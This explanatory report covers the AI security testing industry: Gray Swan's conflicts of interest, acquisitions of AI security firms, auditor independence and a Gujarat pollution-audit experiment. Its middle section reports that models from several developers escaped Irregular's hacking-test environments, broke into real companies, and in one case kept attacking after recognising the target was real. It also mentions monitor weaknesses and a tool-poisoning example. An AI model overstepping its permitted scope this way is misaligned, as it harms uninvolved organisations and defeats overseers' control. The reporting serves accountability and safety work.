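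Gray Swan's customers compete with each other, which gives it some protection against pressure from any one of them. In the Opus 5 figures that Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* confirms that the 2.0% for Opus 5 came from a Gray Swan test. Anthropic can therefore use Gray Swan's benchmark to advertise its lead over Meta and OpenAI, which are also Gray Swan customers. Gray Swan couldn't adjust such a ranking to please one customer without annoying the others.

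System cards can also omit results that outsiders obtain without a commission. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, which OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026, jailbroke GPT-5.2 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% in longer conversations. It also notes that OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figure.

### Zico Kolter's two roles

Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also sits on the board of OpenAI, a Gray Swan customer. In September 2024 OpenAI made him chair of the board's safety and security committee, which can delay the release of a model until the company deals with the committee's concerns.

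Kolter may therefore have to judge a model partly on his own company's tests. As a co-founder he presumably owns part of Gray Swan, which would lose income and prestige if OpenAI stopped using it. Gray Swan also tests models for OpenAI's competitors, which have to trust that nothing it learns about an unreleased model will reach a director of OpenAI.

There is still a good case for having Kolter on the committee. Without someone who knows how models fail, its members would have to rely on what the staff told them. He also has less reason than most directors to play down weaknesses, since Gray Swan earns money when companies worry about them, and he could fall back on his university post. But none of this protects the competitors' secrets, and he would find it hard to remain neutral if OpenAI considered replacing Gray Swan with a cheaper tester.

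Kolter could partly solve the problem by recusing himself from decisions about hiring testers, and the committee could disclose when it relies on Gray Swan's results. But if he withdrew from every decision involving those results, the committee would lose his expertise where it is most useful. Neither Link's announcement, which quotes Kolter as chief scientist, nor OpenAI's account of its outside testing mentions his double role or a recusal. His conflict is more direct than the conflict over the California bill that led Hendrycks to give up his stake.

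### Four developers and one contractor

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that its own models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model entered the systems of a real organisation. All three involved test environments that Irregular had supplied.

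In the exercise, the models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In the most serious incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

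The earliest incidents happened in April, and neither company noticed them until Anthropic's review in late July. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident. OpenAI (2026) made it public on 4 August and described it as separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Meta confirmed its own case to Fortune (2026) and other outlets that week. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

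Google confirmed only on 18 September, after a newspaper report, that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* (The Business Times) reports that Irregular said these breaches were part of the same issue and that it had informed the developers concerned in late July. Google had not considered public disclosure necessary, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

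The developers' counts add up to eight break-ins, but fewer companies were affected because models from several developers attacked the same one.

In an account published in August, Irregular says the problem began in a single scenario about a malicious employee trying to reach a company's data. Its engineers had checked the fictional company's name but missed a little-known website, a mistake Irregular calls "human oversight". Models strayed outside the exercise in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular says monitoring software was little help because it flags most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking exercise.

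Anthropic says each of its three incidents happened in a different scenario, which contradicts Irregular's claim about a single scenario. The shared name can explain only one of the incidents, while the open internet connection helps to explain all three. Unless Irregular is using "scenario" much more broadly than Anthropic, it has described the more excusable mistake as the whole problem.

Irregular's account also left out one customer, Google. Irregular says in the summary that it waited for public comments from all relevant customers, but Google, which it had informed in late July, did not comment until September. Further down, Irregular refers only to "some of the relevant parties". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company never gave a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey,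 told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

### Who answered for the tests

The developers accepted different amounts of responsibility. Meta said Irregular's mistake was the cause. OpenAI also blamed the test environment but promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access and monitoring with outside testers. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Google said it had informed the three companies and the authorities, and one of its vice-presidents stressed that training models to act responsibly is important.

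Anthropic's position fits the facts best. Irregular ran the environment and chose the name, but Anthropic told its models in its instructions that they were offline. It also ran them without the safeguards that it says would have blocked the attacks. Either company might have caught the problem in April by checking the connection before the tests or watching them as they ran.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a single badly configured environment is a problem of managing suppliers, whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would have been a matter of what models can do. The faulty environment explains why four competitors had the same accident, but not why the models behaved differently once they were outside it. An older Claude model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest one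 stopped.

Anthropic moved away from the supplier explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away signs that the targets were real. Google did not regard Gemini's behaviour as this kind of fault, because the model stopped each time, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*.

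The companies whose systems the models entered had not consented to a test, and the two that Anthropic could reach by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusion. The companies can't see the contracts, so they don't know whether the developer or Irregular has agreed to pay for damage. When The Record published its article in August, neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had informed regulators.

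A similar accident at the UK AI Security Institute shows what a tester without commercial clients can disclose. The institute deliberately gave models internet access for a test that began on 25 July, and some of them took actions outside the test's scope. It detected these actions on 28 July, told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report by 4 August. The report named the models and gave the number of incidents, and the institute promised an independent review. Irregular, by contrast, declined to say whether any customer besides the first three was involved. If its contracts resemble OpenAI's excerpts, they probably prevented it from naming Google.

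Irregular seems to have kept its main customers after the affair. OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they were still working with it, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). Globes cites a CNBC report that few organisations can carry out such tests, with METR and Apollo as the other examples. With so few alternatives, a laboratory may find it hard to drop a tester. This should make it easier for Irregular to report bad news, but it also lets the company survive a serious mistake.

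### Anthropic halts outside testing and sets new rules

Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious records. It restarted internal tests after a brief pause, and by 31 August it had let outside firms resume testing unreleased models.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a set of practices:

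- The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before each evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model should try to escape from the environment under close human supervision.
- Instructions should forbid the model to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none.
- A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alert a person if the model leaves the permitted scope, and end the exercise.

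These rules address what went wrong. The instruction not to use the internet is a particularly easy improvement, and it still applies if someone leaves the connection on. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called cutting off internet access one of the "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, was more sympathetic to his fellow tester in the same article and suggested that the field probably needs new best practices.

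The rules also give Anthropic more control over how outsiders test its models. A tester who thinks an evaluation needs the internet must now work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. Irregular has gone further and cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new containment process, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. But Irregular says some tests need the internet to be realistic, because real attackers use it. Tests without it may therefore understate how dangerous a model is.

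## Who bought the companies, and what happened to their people and work?

Between August 2024 and November 2026, larger companies bought or agreed to buy at least eight AI security firms. Robust Intelligence, Lakera and Haize Labs now belong to other companies, while HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Irregular remain independent. Most of the buyers were security vendors such as Cisco, which have generally kept the founders on and put the technology into their own products. Among the exceptions, OpenAI agreed to buy a tool that people use to test its own and its rivals' models, and Beacon bought Haize Labs mainly to improve software it already owns.

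### The sales

Buyers rarely disclose what they paid. Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gives an estimate for Lakera, and Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, repeats the Wall Street Journal's figure for Dreadnode. The only figure for Promptfoo is an older valuation of about $119 million, which CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* takes from PitchBook, a database of private companies. OpenAI may have agreed to pay much more or less than that.

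| Firm | Buyer | Date | Price | Founders or chief executive | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Announced August 2024, completed September 2024 | Undisclosed | Yaron Singer became a vice-president at Cisco | Part of Cisco AI Defense |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Announced April 2025, completed July 2025 | Undisclosed | Ian Swanson became vice-president for the Prisma AIRS product | Part of Prisma AIRS |
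| Invariant Labs | Snyk | Announced June 2025 | Undisclosed | – | Basis for a research arm, Snyk Labs |
| Lakera | Check Point | Announced September 2025 | $300 million (press estimate) | David Haber said he was joining Check Point | Sold under Check Point's name |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced March 2026 | Undisclosed | Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo said they were joining OpenAI | To become part of OpenAI Frontier, with a free version |
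| Haize Labs | Beacon | Announced September 2026 | Undisclosed | Leonard Tang became vice-president of AI research; Steve Li also moved | Turned towards Beacon's own companies |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Announced November 2026 | $95 million (press report) | Brad Palm's team is to join a CrowdStrike research lab | To become part of CrowdStrike's Falcon |

Anaconda, which supplies software to data scientists, bought Enkrypt AI in August 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

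The Dreadnode sale was still pending at the end of November 2026. CrowdStrike expects to complete it in the quarter ending 31 January 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026). OpenAI's purchase was also subject to closing conditions when it was announced, so March 2026 is the date of the agreement, not the handover.

The newer firms in the table sold at a younger age. Robust Intelligence was about five years old when Cisco bought it, and Lakera was about four when it sold. Promptfoo was about two, if it was founded in 2024, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Round-Up* (2026) reports. Invariant Labs spun out of the Swiss university ETH Zurich in 2024, and Snyk bought it a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). This is weaker evidence of a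 trend than it looks, because the table lists only firms that have sold, and a firm founded in 2024 has had only about two years to do so.

### Why security vendors buy

A security vendor already has the customers that a young firm would spend years trying to win. Check Point says it protects more than 100,000 organisations, and Palo Alto Networks (2025) claims more than 70,000. Snyk, which sells tools for writing secure software, has over 4,500 customers, while Gray Swan had just over 20 in May 2026.

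The difference can justify a high price. If one in a hundred of Check Point's customers added Lakera's filter for $50,000 a year, those thousand customers would bring in $50 million a year, and Check Point could earn back the estimated $300 million in six years, before costs. Lakera could have earned the same money by itself, but it would have had to find the customers one at a time, and Robust Intelligence needed a year and a half to find its first.

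Vendors also buy companies to fill gaps in their product range. Palo Alto Networks announced its AI security platform, Prisma AIRS, and its plan to buy Protect AI on the same day. Although it called the platform the industry's most complete, it was buying Protect AI to "more quickly and comprehensively accelerate" its plans for the platform. When the sale closed, an executive at Leidos, a government contractor that used both companies' products, welcomed the chance to "rely on a single vendor" for everything from checking model files to filtering live traffic.

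If a bank wants one supplier for all its security, a vendor with no AI product could lose the bank's other business too. Calcalist lists three similar purchases before Check Point's. Cato Networks bought Aim, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and Tenable bought Apex. Each purchase gave the remaining vendors another reason to buy an AI security company.

They also expect the market to grow quickly. The research firm Gartner forecasts that businesses will spend $2.83 billion on AI security tools in 2026, 83% more than in 2025, and almost $4.78 billion in 2027, according to 中财网's *AI安全市场爆发式增长 HiddenLayer获1亿美元融资* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Forecasts for new markets are often wrong, but if a vendor believes this one, it will not want to spend two years developing its own product.

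Staff are harder to copy than software, and buying a company brings in a whole team that already works together. Check Point paid $300 million for Lakera, which had about 70 employees, 11 of them with doctorates. That is about $4.3 million per employee, although the price also covered Lakera's products and the attack records from its password game, Gandalf. Calcalist says that Check Point evaluated more than 20 start-ups first, so firms that sell AI security are evidently easy to find, but researchers who have spent years on attacks are probably rarer.

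CrowdStrike's purchases suggest that vendors value attack testing less than products that run all the time. In September 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) announced that it would buy Pangea, which secures the AI that businesses build and use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) puts the reported price at $260 million. In November 2026, CrowdStrike was reported to be paying $400 million for Fiddler, which monitors what AI agents do, and $95 million for Dreadnode, which attacks them. The difference may simply reflect the firms' sizes, since Fiddler had raised $100 million in total, while Dreadnode's main funding round had brought in $14 million. But it makes sense that a vendor would pay more for monitoring, because a customer needs it for as long as an agent runs and may test the agent only when something changes.

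### Why founders sell

Founders give almost identical reasons for selling their companies. Haber said Check Point would let Lakera "accelerate and scale our mission globally". Swanson said Palo Alto Networks would help Protect AI "scale our mission", and Webster said joining OpenAI "lets us accelerate this work". These statements come from the buyers' announcements, where a founder is unlikely to say that revenue was disappointing or that investors wanted their money back.

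Still, the founders' wish for a larger sales force is plausible. HiddenLayer's revenue shows how small the market was until recently. According to 中财网, its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) grew more than tenfold in the year to September 2026, reaching tens of millions of dollars. If it is now $30 million, it was less than $3 million a year earlier, two years after the company had raised $50 million. Singer, Swanson and Haber all sold before or around the start of this growth. They could not have known it was coming, and Singer had seen customers stop spending in 2023.

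Each sale also makes it harder for the remaining independent firms to win customers. When Cisco or Palo Alto Networks includes AI protection in a product that a bank already uses, an independent firm must persuade the bank to pay extra for something better. Buyers struggle to tell which filter is better, so many will keep the one they have. Founders who expect this have a good reason to sell before another competitor does.

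Dreadnode raised $14 million in early 2025, and the reported price of its sale to CrowdStrike less than two years later was almost seven times that amount. CrowdStrike is to pay mostly in cash and the rest in stock, which recipients will get over time if they meet certain conditions. Buyers commonly use such terms to give staff a reason to stay after a sale.

Tang gave a more unusual reason for selling Haize Labs. "The Fortune 500 will have no shortage of AI," he said, according to Dina (2026), in *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong*. He thought it was harder, and more worthwhile, to make AI useful to the businesses where most people work. Haize had already been doing some of this work through a free programme for small businesses in New York. BetaKit, a Canadian news site, reports that the programme, whose customers included family restaurants and immigration law firms,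 was part of what attracted Beacon.

But Haize had also claimed "insurmountable demand" from major banks, insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic in a company description on PamPam. Few founders with that much demand would sell to a buyer that mainly needs their staff for its own projects. Haize may have exaggerated the demand, or the work may have been too labour-intensive to make much profit. The sale price would help settle the question, but neither company has disclosed it.

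### Robust Intelligence inside Cisco

Cisco had invested in Robust Intelligence before buying it. Cisco (2024) said it wanted to put the firm's technology into the security and networking products that already carry its customers' data. For example, a Cisco product on a customer's network could check both an employee's message to a chatbot and the chatbot's answer, so the customer would not have to add a filter to each application.

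This is an advantage over a start-up's filter, but Cisco overstated it by promising to see "all of a customer's AI traffic". A network product can't inspect messages that don't pass through it, such as those an employee sends from a phone at home.

Singer stayed after the sale. Profiles of him on Constellation Research and The Org both list him as Cisco's vice-president of engineering for AI, but they share most of their wording, so they count as one source. Neither shows how long he has held the post. Robust Intelligence no longer sells under its own name. Cisco says the firm is "at the core" of AI Defense, the product that grew out of the purchase, and of a second project, Foundation AI.

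Cisco also kept publishing attack research. Singer and several colleagues from Robust Intelligence tested DeepSeek's model in January 2025, four months after the sale closed. Other Cisco employees wrote the later studies of open-weight and commercial models. Cisco's website still presents several of Robust Intelligence's earlier findings, including the automated jailbreaks from *Tree of Attacks* and a warning that further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

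The sale probably changed the purpose of the research. Start-ups publish to become known, but Cisco is already well known. Cisco's later studies used AI Defense to run the attacks, so they advertise the product as well as inform the public. Cisco has little to lose by embarrassing a model's developer, and it has more money for such studies than Robust Intelligence had. But its managers have no obvious reason to fund research into a weakness that AI Defense can't detect.

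Outside customers can still buy the technology, but only from Cisco as part of a larger product range. This suits companies that already use Cisco's equipment. It is less clear what happened to early customers such as Expedia, which had bought the product partly to find faults in its predictive models.

### Lakera under Check Point's name

Check Point planned to make Lakera's Zurich headquarters its worldwide centre for AI security research, alongside its existing development centre in Tel Aviv. That is a larger role than a small purchase usually gets. The announcement gave no new titles to Lakera's three founders, Haber, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft, but the plan for Zurich suggests that Check Point wanted the team to stay together.

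The Lakera brand has mostly disappeared. Calcalist's report at the time of the sale called the products Lakera Red and Lakera Guard. The announcement of the purchase on Check Point's website now calls them Check Point AI Red Teaming and Check Point AI Agent Security. Check Point seems to have edited the press release after publishing it.

Lakera's public research has continued. Its staff published the b3 benchmark around the time of the sale, and the UK AI Security Institute's toolkit includes the test code, so other people could maintain it if Check Point stopped. Anyone who has a copy of the attack prompt sets that Lakera released earlier can also keep using them.

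Gandalf will probably also stay open to the public, because its new owner, Check Point, needs new players to keep its collection of attacks current. It is less clear whether researchers will get more of the data. Lakera released part of the collection when it was trying to become known, but Check Point is already well known and has less to gain from releasing more.

Lakera's customers can still buy both products. But a company that uses Check Point's security products can no longer hire Lakera to attack them and expect an outsider's opinion, because the testers and the filter now have the same owner. The same is true of a growing part of the industry, since most firms that are good at attacking AI applications either sell a filter or belong to a company that does.

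### What other vendors did with their purchases

Palo Alto Networks gave Swanson a job running Prisma AIRS, which absorbed his company's product. Prisma AIRS covers model scanning, red teaming and filters, and Palo Alto Networks promised it would combine Protect AI's tools with Palo Alto's own. The two companies still looked separate for a few weeks, and they had different booths at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025.

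Protect AI had also supplied LLM Guard, a free filtering toolkit. Researchers were still comparing it with other filters in papers published in 2026, so the code remained usable after the sale. Its poor results in one of those papers could mean that development has slowed, but could equally mean that the test was hard. It is unclear whether anyone is still improving the code, which matters a great deal for a filter because attackers keep improving their methods.

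Snyk's purchase of Invariant Labs did the most to keep an acquired research group doing research. Invariant had worked on problems such as tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which an AI agent reads before using the tool. The description of a seemingly harmless calculator, for instance, might contain an instruction to send the user's files elsewhere. Snyk used the purchase to set up a research arm, Snyk Labs, according to CRN's *Snyk Strengthens Its Hand Against Emerging AI Threats With Acquisition*. But the lab's purpose is to improve the services Snyk sells, so its researchers may struggle to get time for questions unrelated to those services.

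CrowdStrike's plans for Dreadnode are the clearest example of a vendor turning attacks into a product feature. Dreadnode's software runs more than 100 known attack types against a customer's model or agent and ranks the weaknesses it finds. CrowdStrike (2026) says it will turn these findings into suggested rules for Falcon Guardian, its software for protecting agents as they run. If a test showed that an agent followed instructions hidden in calendar invitations, Guardian might suggest a rule that stops the agent from sending email after it reads an invitation.

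This is better for the customer than a report that nobody acts on. It also keeps what the testers learn within CrowdStrike. The company says data from Dreadnode's tests will improve SafeMind, its own set of AI models. A university group that studies the same weakness will not see that data unless CrowdStrike publishes it.

Dreadnode's staff may still do research that extends beyond any one customer's system. They are to join CrowdStrike's Cyber Superintelligence Lab, and CrowdStrike wants to use their technology to measure what frontier models can do in hacking and security. However, Dreadnode is a tiny part of CrowdStrike's plans. Three weeks after announcing the purchase, CrowdStrike agreed to buy the security company Zscaler for $43.9 billion, over 460 times Dreadnode's reported price. A lab that small can easily lose its budget in a reorganisation, even if nobody decides to stop attack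 research.

### OpenAI and a tool that tests its rivals

Promptfoo's users can run the same attacks against applications built on different developers' models. For example, a bank choosing between GPT, Claude and Gemini for its chatbot could test all three and pick the one that leaked the least information. The people who write these tests will now work for OpenAI, which sells GPT.

OpenAI wants to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents at work. Businesses on Frontier would then get automated attack tests without needing a separate supplier. Many of them would otherwise never test their agents, so the purchase could well make ordinary business software safer.

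OpenAI also promised to keep developing the open-source version. D'Angelo, one of Promptfoo's two founders, said in a post quoted by CRN that the team would keep maintaining the project, accept outside contributions, support "multiple providers and models", and continue to serve customers.

Support for other developers' models matters more than the promise to keep the code public. OpenAI could do that and still make the code useless for comparing developers' models by not updating it when Anthropic or Google releases a new one.

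D'Angelo made these promises when OpenAI announced the purchase, before either side had to keep them. Open-source projects leave a public record of changes, so outsiders can check how soon the tool works with a rival's new model compared with one of OpenAI's own. They can also check whether the project accepts a contributor's attack that works particularly well against GPT. If the best new features appeared only in Frontier, the free version could remain open but slowly become obsolete.

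Customers also have to consider what they reveal, because a red-teaming report lists ways to break their software. A business that has built its product on Claude may not want that list to reach OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor, even if OpenAI firmly promises to keep it from its sales staff. Such a customer could run the free version on its own computers. Anthropic and Google would have even more reason to keep an OpenAI subsidiary away from their unreleased models.

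The most likely loss is that the public will learn less about OpenAI. Promptfoo's jailbreak figures for GPT-5.2 had filled a gap in OpenAI's system card. Promptfoo's staff can still look for such weaknesses, and they may now find them before a model's release, when OpenAI has time to respond. But OpenAI will decide whether to publish the results.

Infosecurity Magazine described OpenAI's purchase as part of a wider move by AI companies to bring security expertise in-house. Its other examples from March 2026 were Databricks, a data and AI company that bought two start-ups for a product that detects cyberattacks, and Google, which completed its $32 billion purchase of the cloud security company Wiz. Neither example involved a firm whose main business was attacking other developers' models. That leaves OpenAI's purchase as the only such case here, which is too little evidence to conclude that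 frontier laboratories are buying the companies that test their models.

### Haize Labs leaves the laboratories

Beacon is a Toronto holding company that buys software businesses and adds AI to their products. Its companies supply software to more than 22,000 businesses and institutions, including campgrounds and construction firms. It grew from just over 30 companies in June 2026 to 45 about fourteen weeks later.

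Haize's team has become Beacon's applied AI research group. Tang leads it and is responsible for the AI system that Beacon installs across its companies. His co-founder Li moved with him. Richard Liu, the third founder named in Tang's conference biography, had probably left before the sale, since Simplify reports that the company's team page listed only Tang and Li as co-founders.

The new work is very different from testing a frontier model. A campground's booking software might soon include an agent that answers guests and issues refunds. Haize's staff could check whether a guest can persuade the agent to refund someone else's stay, or whether it offers an August vacancy that doesn't exist. The campground's owner could never have hired Haize to do this, but Beacon can have the work done once and use it in many products. The research group lists reusable AI tools first among its announced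 priorities.

Most of this work won't be for sale to outsiders, unlike Cisco's filter or Promptfoo's software. Haize had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic and sold monitoring tools to large companies, but it is unclear whether any of these customers can still hire the team. The laboratories can turn to Gray Swan or Irregular instead, which would give those firms more work but leave fewer testers to choose from. A regulator or newspaper that wanted Haize's opinion of a new model would depend on Beacon to make staff available.

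Haize and its buyer, Beacon, also shared an investor, the venture firm General Catalyst. General Catalyst led Haize's $12.5 million funding round, according to the company's recruiting materials as quoted by Simplify, and the description on PamPam also lists "GC" as a backer. *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up* (Dina, 2026) reports that General Catalyst led Beacon's $225 million round in June 2026. *AI rollup company Beacon closes $225-million Series C round* (Scott, 2026) says the money was for more acquisitions, and Beacon bought Haize three months after the round.

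This isn't improper in itself. An investor that knows both companies may well be the first to see that they suit each other. But General Catalyst had money in both the buyer and the seller, so it had less reason than an ordinary investor to push for the highest price, and good reason to prefer a sale to Beacon over one to a stranger. If Haize was struggling, a sale within the same investor's portfolio would also have let it exit without embarrassment. Because the price is secret, nobody outside the deal can tell whether Haize sold from strength or weakness. The $100 million valuation in some reports doesn't help much, since Simplify found no primary source for it.

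What happened to Haize has little to do with attack research itself. Its people still have jobs that use their skills, and small businesses may benefit more from those skills than OpenAI did. But for anyone who wants outsiders to keep testing frontier models, this outcome was worse than the sale of Robust Intelligence, Lakera or Promptfoo, because it is no longer clear that either the team or a product is available for that work.

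### Who is still independent?

HiddenLayer chose to raise money instead of selling itself. Delta-v Capital led its $100 million round in September 2026, and 中财网 reports that the company will spend most of the money on sales staff and sales partners as it expands into Europe and the Middle East. It is thus paying to build the sales network that Lakera and Protect AI gained by being acquired. More than 90% of HiddenLayer's recent growth came from customers it had won in the past year, so few of its customers have yet had to decide whether to renew.

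HiddenLayer's largest groups of customers are financial firms and big technology companies, and it also works for defence and intelligence agencies. One client is a frontier laboratory whose model has more than 700 million weekly users, although HiddenLayer probably depends on that client much less than a specialist tester would.

Gray Swan is also still independent. According to its funding announcement, the company will use the $40 million it raised in May 2026 to increase sales, work more closely with the laboratories and hire more people. Forbes BiH reported a valuation of $200 million, which is less than Check Point reportedly paid for Lakera.

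Irregular has not announced a sale either. Mindgard and Virtue AI, both founded by academics, also appear to be independent, though the only evidence is that nobody has reported a purchase. More of these firms may be bought soon. In November 2026 alone, besides CrowdStrike's deals, the compliance company Vanta agreed to buy Pillar Security, which tests and protects AI agents, and Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay $4.5 billion for Applied Compute, which helps companies train and run open-weight models.

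Some of the remaining firms' investors are plausible buyers, such as Microsoft and IBM for HiddenLayer and Snowflake for Gray Swan. Cisco owned a stake in Robust Intelligence before buying the rest, though most such investments never lead to a takeover. If Gray Swan's professors did decide to sell, Snowflake would be a potential buyer already familiar with the product.

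## Can testers paid by the companies they test stay independent?

Gray Swan and Irregular have no parent company, but they earn money from developers whose models they attack. Other industries have long worked this way. In a field experiment in India, auditors often lied when the company they audited chose and paid them, and lied much less when it didn't. Bias is harder to prove in AI testing than in that case, and some testers also have a reason to be too harsh. Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026 that still let a company choose and pay its own auditor.

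### What an unwelcome result costs

A developer that pays for testing can influence the tester without making threats, because it chose the tester, can decline to renew the contract, and controls access to its unreleased models. A tester nearing renewal can foresee what it might lose by publishing a paper that damages the developer.

Suppose publishing the paper creates a 10% chance of losing a $2 million contract. The expected cost is $200,000. For a contract a tenth the size, it is $20,000. If the publicity would bring in $50,000 of new business, a firm that cares only about money should publish if it has the smaller contract but not if it has the larger one.

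These figures probably understate the pressure, because they cover only one contract period. A tester that expects to keep a client for five years could lose up to five times as much. A loss also matters more to a smaller firm, since losing $2 million would hurt a company with an income of $20 million but could close one with an income of $3 million.

A tester under this pressure can favor the client without lying. It can make 10 attempts at each goal instead of 100, or check embarrassing results more carefully than flattering ones. Both choices are easy to defend, and the tester may not notice a pattern.

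Credit ratings provide some evidence that larger sums produce more bias. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

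### Why a paid tester might be honest anyway

Testers also have a reputation to protect. If the firm with the $2 million contract earns another $10 million from other clients, it might lose $5 million of that if those clients learned it had hidden a flaw. In that case, hiding the flaw would lose the firm more on average than the $200,000 it saves if the chance of discovery is above 4%.

The chance of discovery is probably well above 4% for a published test of a public model, because competitors attack the same models and compare results. It is close to zero when only one firm has seen an unreleased version, under a confidential contract. Reputation is therefore a stronger check on testers when outsiders can verify their results.

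Having many customers also helps a tester stay independent when those customers compete with each other, as Gray Swan's do. But their rivalry doesn't protect against the interests they share. All the laboratories want businesses to feel safe buying AI agents, so all of them might prefer a tester whose methods produce lower attack success rates for every model.

Paid testers can also argue that nobody else gets access to the models before release. A slightly biased test at that stage may prevent harm that a neutral test a month later would be too late to stop. This is a good argument for paid testing, but not a reason to trust the results more.

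The best reply is that clients often want bad news. A bank that pays for a private test wants to find vulnerabilities before criminals do, and could fairly complain about a tester who found none. Payment becomes a problem when the client needs the report to satisfy someone else, such as a regulator or the public, as with the pollution audits in the Indian experiment.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

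In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

The rules looked strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. The regulator also punished plants, cutting off the electricity or water of about 10% of those in the study at least once in the year before the experiment.

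Many of the audits were probably fake, because the prices were too low to cover all the measurements that auditors reported. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees.

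The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which applied to the audits of 2009 and 2010 and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
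- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. This let Duflo and colleagues compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

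Under the old system, the auditors' reports had little to do with what the colleges measured. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range in which the colleges found only 19%. They also reported narrow passes for some very clean plants, probably because making up an unremarkable number was cheaper than documenting an excellent one.

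Across all pollutants, auditors reported almost 85% of readings at these plants as within the limit when only about 56% were, so the rate of false passes was 29 percentage points. The new system lowered this rate by 23 points, or about 80%. Some auditors were still dishonest under the new system, which gave 39% of plants a narrow pass for airborne particles when the true share was 14%.

Around 30% of plants submitted no audit in a typical year, which could have distorted the comparison. Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the missing plants and still estimated a large fall in false passes, of 19 points instead of 23.

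Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants where the central fund paid it than at plants that paid it themselves, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. These auditors' honesty depended on who paid them, which should worry anyone who relies on the personal integrity of AI testers.

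Emissions also fell. About six months after the last audits, they were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. If emissions followed a bell curve, a reduction of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, presumably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those plants now expected to be caught.

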